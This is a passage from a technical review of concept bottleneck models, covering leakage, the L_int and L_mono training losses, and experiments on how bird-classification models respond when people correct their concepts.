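The first term on the right depends only on the dataset, so the model can reduce the loss only by increasing the second term, which sufficiency requires to be large. In the three-species dataset, the loss cannot fall below 0.67 bits without a residual, but it can reach zero with a residual that records size.

The proof assumes that corrections are already localized, so it does not show how a model comes to meet the second condition. It also assumes that the label predictor can represent the true relation between bottleneck and label, which a linear layer may not be able to do. Finally, it averages over the whole distribution of inputs instead of a limited training set.

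Several existing methods resemble L_int. RandInt corrects a random share of the concepts at each step, so Espinosa Zarlenga treats it as an approximation of L_int. MixCEM's third loss term is closer, but it removes the residuals, whereas L_int keeps them. Independent training of a scalar CBM is the extreme case in which λ_int is so large that nothing else affects the label predictor. L_int only requires running the label predictor a second time, which added about 10% to the training time for a CEM.

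### The appeal to simplicity

L_int does not directly reward localization, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks optimizing for it directly is probably intractable when the representations have many dimensions. He suggests that localization may arise anyway because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions when several fit the data equally well.

Suppose we repeatedly give the model the true beak colour during training and have it predict the species. The label predictor could use that value, leaving the encoder to supply only the rest, such as size. If it ignored the value, the encoder would have to encode beak colour a second time elsewhere in the bottleneck. The first solution is simpler because the encoder has less to learn. If training tends to find the simpler solution, the beak information will stay in the unit that the correction changes, and the label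 predictor will use that unit.

He presents this as a hypothesis. His most direct evidence comes from an ordinary network trained on incomplete CUB without a concept loss. He assigned a concept to each of 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer and trained the network with L_int, which sets those neurons to the true concept values. The network then responded to corrections, and its own values for the neurons predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

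That is a striking result for a network with no concept loss, but simplicity bias is not the only possible explanation. The network still received the concept labels through L_int, so the label predictor learned how much a true "black beak" should count towards each species. The ordinary label loss then rewards the encoder for giving that neuron values that work with those weights, and values close to the truth work well. The test doesn't measure whether this solution is simpler than the alternatives. The concepts are also less accurate than in models with a concept loss, whose average AUC on the same task was about 94%.

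### Which leaky models respond to corrections

In the main experiments, a simulated expert corrected whole groups of concepts on incomplete CUB, which has 22 concepts. Without L_int, several leaky models responded about as well as an independently trained CBM, or better: CEMs and ProbCBMs, both trained with RandInt, and Hybrid CBMs with a few extra units. This refutes the claim that leakage always prevents a model from responding to corrections.

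Other leaky models gained nothing from corrections or became less accurate. They included joint logit CBMs, Hybrid CBMs with 500 extra units and CEMs trained without RandInt. When Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the test with all 112 concepts, these models improved with expert corrections, though the CEM without RandInt improved only slightly. So the missing concepts partly explain why corrections hadn't helped before.

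After he added L_int, all of these models responded well to corrections. The large Hybrid CBM's result is the most surprising, because its 500 extra units can easily identify the species by themselves, and RandInt had not solved the problem for this design. He chose λ_int from four values by how well the model responded to corrections on validation data, so the experiments show what L_int can do when tuned for this purpose.

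Before any corrections, the large Hybrid CBM with L_int also predicted species more accurately than the independent CBM, at 73.31% against 47.61%. Its accuracy was close to the CEM's 74.4% in the MixCEM experiments, whose settings Espinosa Zarlenga reused. Its concept predictions were almost as good as the independent CBM's, with an average AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. After several corrections, the Hybrid CBM was more accurate than the independent CBM was with every concept corrected, so its extra units must still have been contributing.

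He found similar trends on four more tasks: CUB with all 312 original attributes, CIFAR-10, incomplete AwA2, and SUN, a collection of scene photographs. SUN has 717 classes but only about 20 photographs of each, so a network can easily memorise the training set through its extra units. He therefore switched off 75% of these units at random during training.

On incomplete AwA2, jointly trained soft CBMs using L_int started out more accurate than independent CBMs but lost accuracy as the expert began to correct their concepts. Correcting a concept in a soft CBM overwrites the leaked information, so L_int has no residual to preserve. L_int is therefore better suited to CEMs and Hybrid CBMs.

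### Do similar weights show similar reasoning?

Critics of leakage could reply that accuracy and corrections don't matter if the model no longer bases its predictions on its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga tested whether it still does by comparing the label predictors of the independent CBM and the Hybrid CBM. For each species, he counted how many of the five largest weights in one were also among the five largest in the other.

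| Models compared | Average overlap out of five |
|---|---|
| Two independent CBMs with different random seeds | 4.45 |
| Independent CBM and Hybrid CBM with L_int | 4.31 |
| Independent CBM and Hybrid CBM without L_int | 2.01 |

The Hybrid CBM has 522 units to choose from, and five chosen at random would share an average of about 0.05 units with the independent CBM's five. The difference between 4.31 and 4.45 is not statistically significant. Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern with longer and shorter lists, and he asks why researchers should call one of these models interpretable and not the other.

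The overlap shows that the two models rank the named concepts similarly for each species, but it is weak evidence of how much the unnamed units contribute. Suppose "black beak" has a weight of 2 for ravens, and each of the 500 extra units has a weight of 0.1. None of the extra units makes the top five, but if they all have a value of 1, together they add 50 to the score, while the beak adds at most 2. Their values are also unbounded, so a single extra unit with a value of 30 would add 3. A fairer comparison would measure how much of each score comes from the named concepts.

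The accuracy results suggest that the extra units matter a great deal. The two models predict concepts about equally well, but the Hybrid CBM's accuracy in identifying birds is almost 26 percentage points higher. Most of that difference must come from information outside the named concepts. The comparison does not carry over directly to a CEM, whose weights apply to unnamed entries.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, contains a stricter test. It defines a model as interpretable to a user if the two reach the same result from the same inputs, once the inputs and results are translated into terms the user knows. A birdwatcher who learns only that a bird has black wings and a black beak cannot tell a crow from a raven. If a model tells them apart while displaying only those two concepts, it fails the test for photographs of those birds, however similar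 its largest weights are to another model's.

The paper also treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so the model could be interpretable for goldfinches but not for crows. This is close to Espinosa Zarlenga's own position in 2026, that a partial explanation is still useful. He adds that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems to confuse the prediction with the true label. If a CBM with hard concepts answers "crow" for every bird with black wings and a black beak, its concepts fully explain that answer, even when the bird is a raven and the answer is wrong.

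### A correct answer that makes the prediction worse

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the increase in average label loss after a person sets some concepts to their true values. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

Their proof uses a small artificial example, restated here with birds. Suppose a birdwatching game awards 1 point for a yellow breast and 10 points for a large bird, and a model predicts the total points from a photograph. Half of the birds have yellow breasts and half are large, independently of each other. "Yellow breast" is the only labelled concept, and the model gets it wrong in 1% of photographs.

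The model also has a one-bit residual, which is 1 if exactly one of "predicted yellow" and "large" is true, and 0 otherwise. The label predictor infers the size by comparing this bit with the breast value. If the two differ, the bird is large. This always gives the correct size as long as the breast value is the one the model predicted, even if that prediction was wrong. The next table shows what happens in the 1% of photographs where the prediction was wrong.

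| Bird | True points | Predicted breast | Residual bit | Predicted points | Points after correcting the breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, large | 11 | not yellow | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Yellow, small | 1 | not yellow | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Not yellow, large | 10 | yellow | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Not yellow, small | 0 | yellow | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Before the correction, each prediction is off by 1 point. Afterwards, the model has the breast right but the size wrong, so each prediction is off by 10 points. The average squared error over all photographs rises from 0.01 to 1.

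Both conditions for benign leakage hold, the first only approximately. Once the true breast colour is known, the photograph adds one bit about the points, the bird's size, and the residual supplies 0.92 bits of that. Localization holds exactly, because the breast value adds one bit to the residual and the true breast colour is also worth one bit. But once the residual is known, the breast value also reveals the bird's size. Localization can still hold because it measures only how much information the breast value adds, not what that information is about.

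Reducing the model's error rate for the breast brings sufficiency closer to exact, and increasing the points for size makes the harm arbitrarily large. The unlimited harm therefore depends on a numerical label and a squared loss. If we count only wrong answers, the correction does no harm in this example, because the model gives the wrong number of points in 1% of photographs both before and after it.

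The example also does not count against L_int. A model trained with L_int would have a high loss after the correction and could reduce it to zero by storing the size in the residual. So the theorem shows that the two conditions are too weak, which Espinosa Zarlenga had partly conceded when he wrote that they do not by themselves make a model respond to corrections. The more serious problem for L_int is that it covers only the case where a person corrects every concept.

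### Harm along the way

In practice, people rarely correct every concept. Suppose a model gives "raven" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a raven. Correcting the beak lowers this to 0.5, and correcting the size as well raises it to 0.9. L_int penalises only the final state, where the loss is a low 0.11, so it does not penalise the drop to 0.5 that a birdwatcher gets by correcting only the beak.

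Verghese and colleagues add a second loss, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that increases the label loss. If S is the set of concepts already corrected and i is the next one, the penalty is

max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S).

In the raven example, the first correction raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.69, so the penalty is 0.18. The second correction lowers the loss, so its penalty is zero. With 50 concepts, there are far too many possible corrections to check, so the method samples five at each training step, from every stage between the first correction and the last.

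The model could also reduce this penalty by distorting its concept predictions, for example by starting from a worse prediction so that the correction looks more helpful. To prevent this, L_mono does not send gradients through the predicted concepts, so it can only change the residual and the label predictor.

They first tested both losses on artificial data with five known concepts and between 2 and 15 unknown ones. With only five concepts to correct, they could check every combination of corrections and all 120 orders. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than making no corrections. L_int removed the average harm after all five corrections but not the harm along the way. Adding L_mono reduced the worst harm along the way by up to 99.7%. L_mono on its own was less effective than L_int at preventing harm after the last correction.

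### The results on CUB

For CUB, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 original attributes and trained three Hybrid CBMs on each set: one with neither new loss, one with L_int and one with both. Each model received image features from a frozen CLIP network and had 32 extra units. The researchers then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

Without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting them lowered the label loss by 0.0019, so L_int worked as intended once every concept was correct. But 91.2% of the correction sequences still passed through at least one harmful state. Adding L_mono cut this to 51.4%.

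The harm behind these percentages was small. A sequence counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point. With L_int alone, the worst state across all the sampled sequences raised the average loss by 0.0054, which is like lowering the probability of the correct species from 0.500 to 0.497. With L_mono, the worst increase was 0.0004. These are averages over the test photographs, so a correction could still badly damage the prediction for one bird while improving it for another.

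Some of the remaining harm may also come from the test itself. The experiment used CUB's noisy original annotations for each photograph, so some of the "true" values are probably wrong. It also corrected concepts individually, while Espinosa Zarlenga corrected whole groups. If a user sets "black wings" to true and the model's value for "brown wings" stays high, the label predictor receives a combination that may never have occurred in training. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some of their states are implausible, and that people or policies would not choose corrections at random.

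The new losses barely affected species accuracy, which was 77.94% without them, 78.21% with L_int and 78.11% with both. The mean squared error of the concept predictions rose slightly, from 0.1410 to 0.1558 (about 10%) with L_int and to 0.1461 (about 4%) with both. L_int replaces all the predicted concepts with true ones, so it cannot distort the predictions directly. It probably makes the label predictor rely more on the concepts, so that the ordinary label loss affects their predicted values more strongly.

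Harm was more common when the concept set left out more information about the species. The association was modest, although Verghese and colleagues describe incompleteness as a strong predictor of harm. A one-standard-deviation increase in incompleteness was associated with increases of 0.19 standard deviations in the share of harmful sequences and 0.08 standard deviations in the worst harm during a sequence. By their estimate, even their most complete set left about 60% of the uncertainty about the species unexplained, so the study provides little evidence about nearly complete sets.

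### What this leaves open for CEMs

All these experiments used Hybrid CBMs, in which a correction replaces one number and leaves the residual unchanged. The definition of harm also assumes that corrections work this way. In a CEM, a correction swaps one vector for another, which also changes the leaked information.

The swap might prevent the kind of harm seen in the points game. If both vectors for "yellow breast" encode the bird's size, the label predictor can decode it correctly whichever one the user selects. But correcting one concept does not change the vectors for the others. If the vector for "black beak" encodes size relative to the model's original prediction for the breast, correcting the breast could still make the label predictor decode the wrong size. The results for Hybrid CBMs don't show which of these happens in a trained CEM.

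RandInt may already give CEMs some protection, because it trains them on bottlenecks where only some concepts are correct. It trains for a low loss in those states but does not penalise a correction that raises the loss. IntCEM trains on sequences of corrections, but its prediction loss compares only the first and last states. In Espinosa Zarlenga's tests, the accuracy of CEMs with RandInt rose on average as the expert corrected more concepts. These results do not settle the question either, because an average over random orders can rise steadily even if many individual orders pass through a harmful state.

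Applying L_mono to a CEM would also require some redesign. In a Hybrid CBM, the method can block gradients through the concept values and let them through the residual. A CEM keeps both kinds of information in the same vectors. A developer could block gradients through the concept probability alone, but L_mono would still change the vectors used to compute that probability.

### Leakage about other concepts

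*Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts well-controlled task leakage but rejects all inter-concept leakage, arguing that it interferes with the match between the model's concepts and the user's.

The points game supports this view in one respect, because its problem came from a residual that depended on the model's prediction for a labelled concept. A simpler case is a residual that stores a copy of the beak colour. If a birdwatcher sets "black beak" to false, the copy still indicates a black beak, and the label predictor can still use it. The birdwatcher cannot see or correct the copy, which also adds nothing that the concept set lacks.

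Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage mostly agrees. If the residual held a perfect copy of the beak colour, the beak component would add no information to the rest of the bottleneck. The true beak colour adds 0.92 bits to the wing colour, so localization would fail. His training method is less strict, because L_int measures the loss when the true beak colour is already in the bottleneck, and a second copy does not change the best loss the model can reach. Only the simplicity hypothesis gives a reason to expect training to remove the copy.
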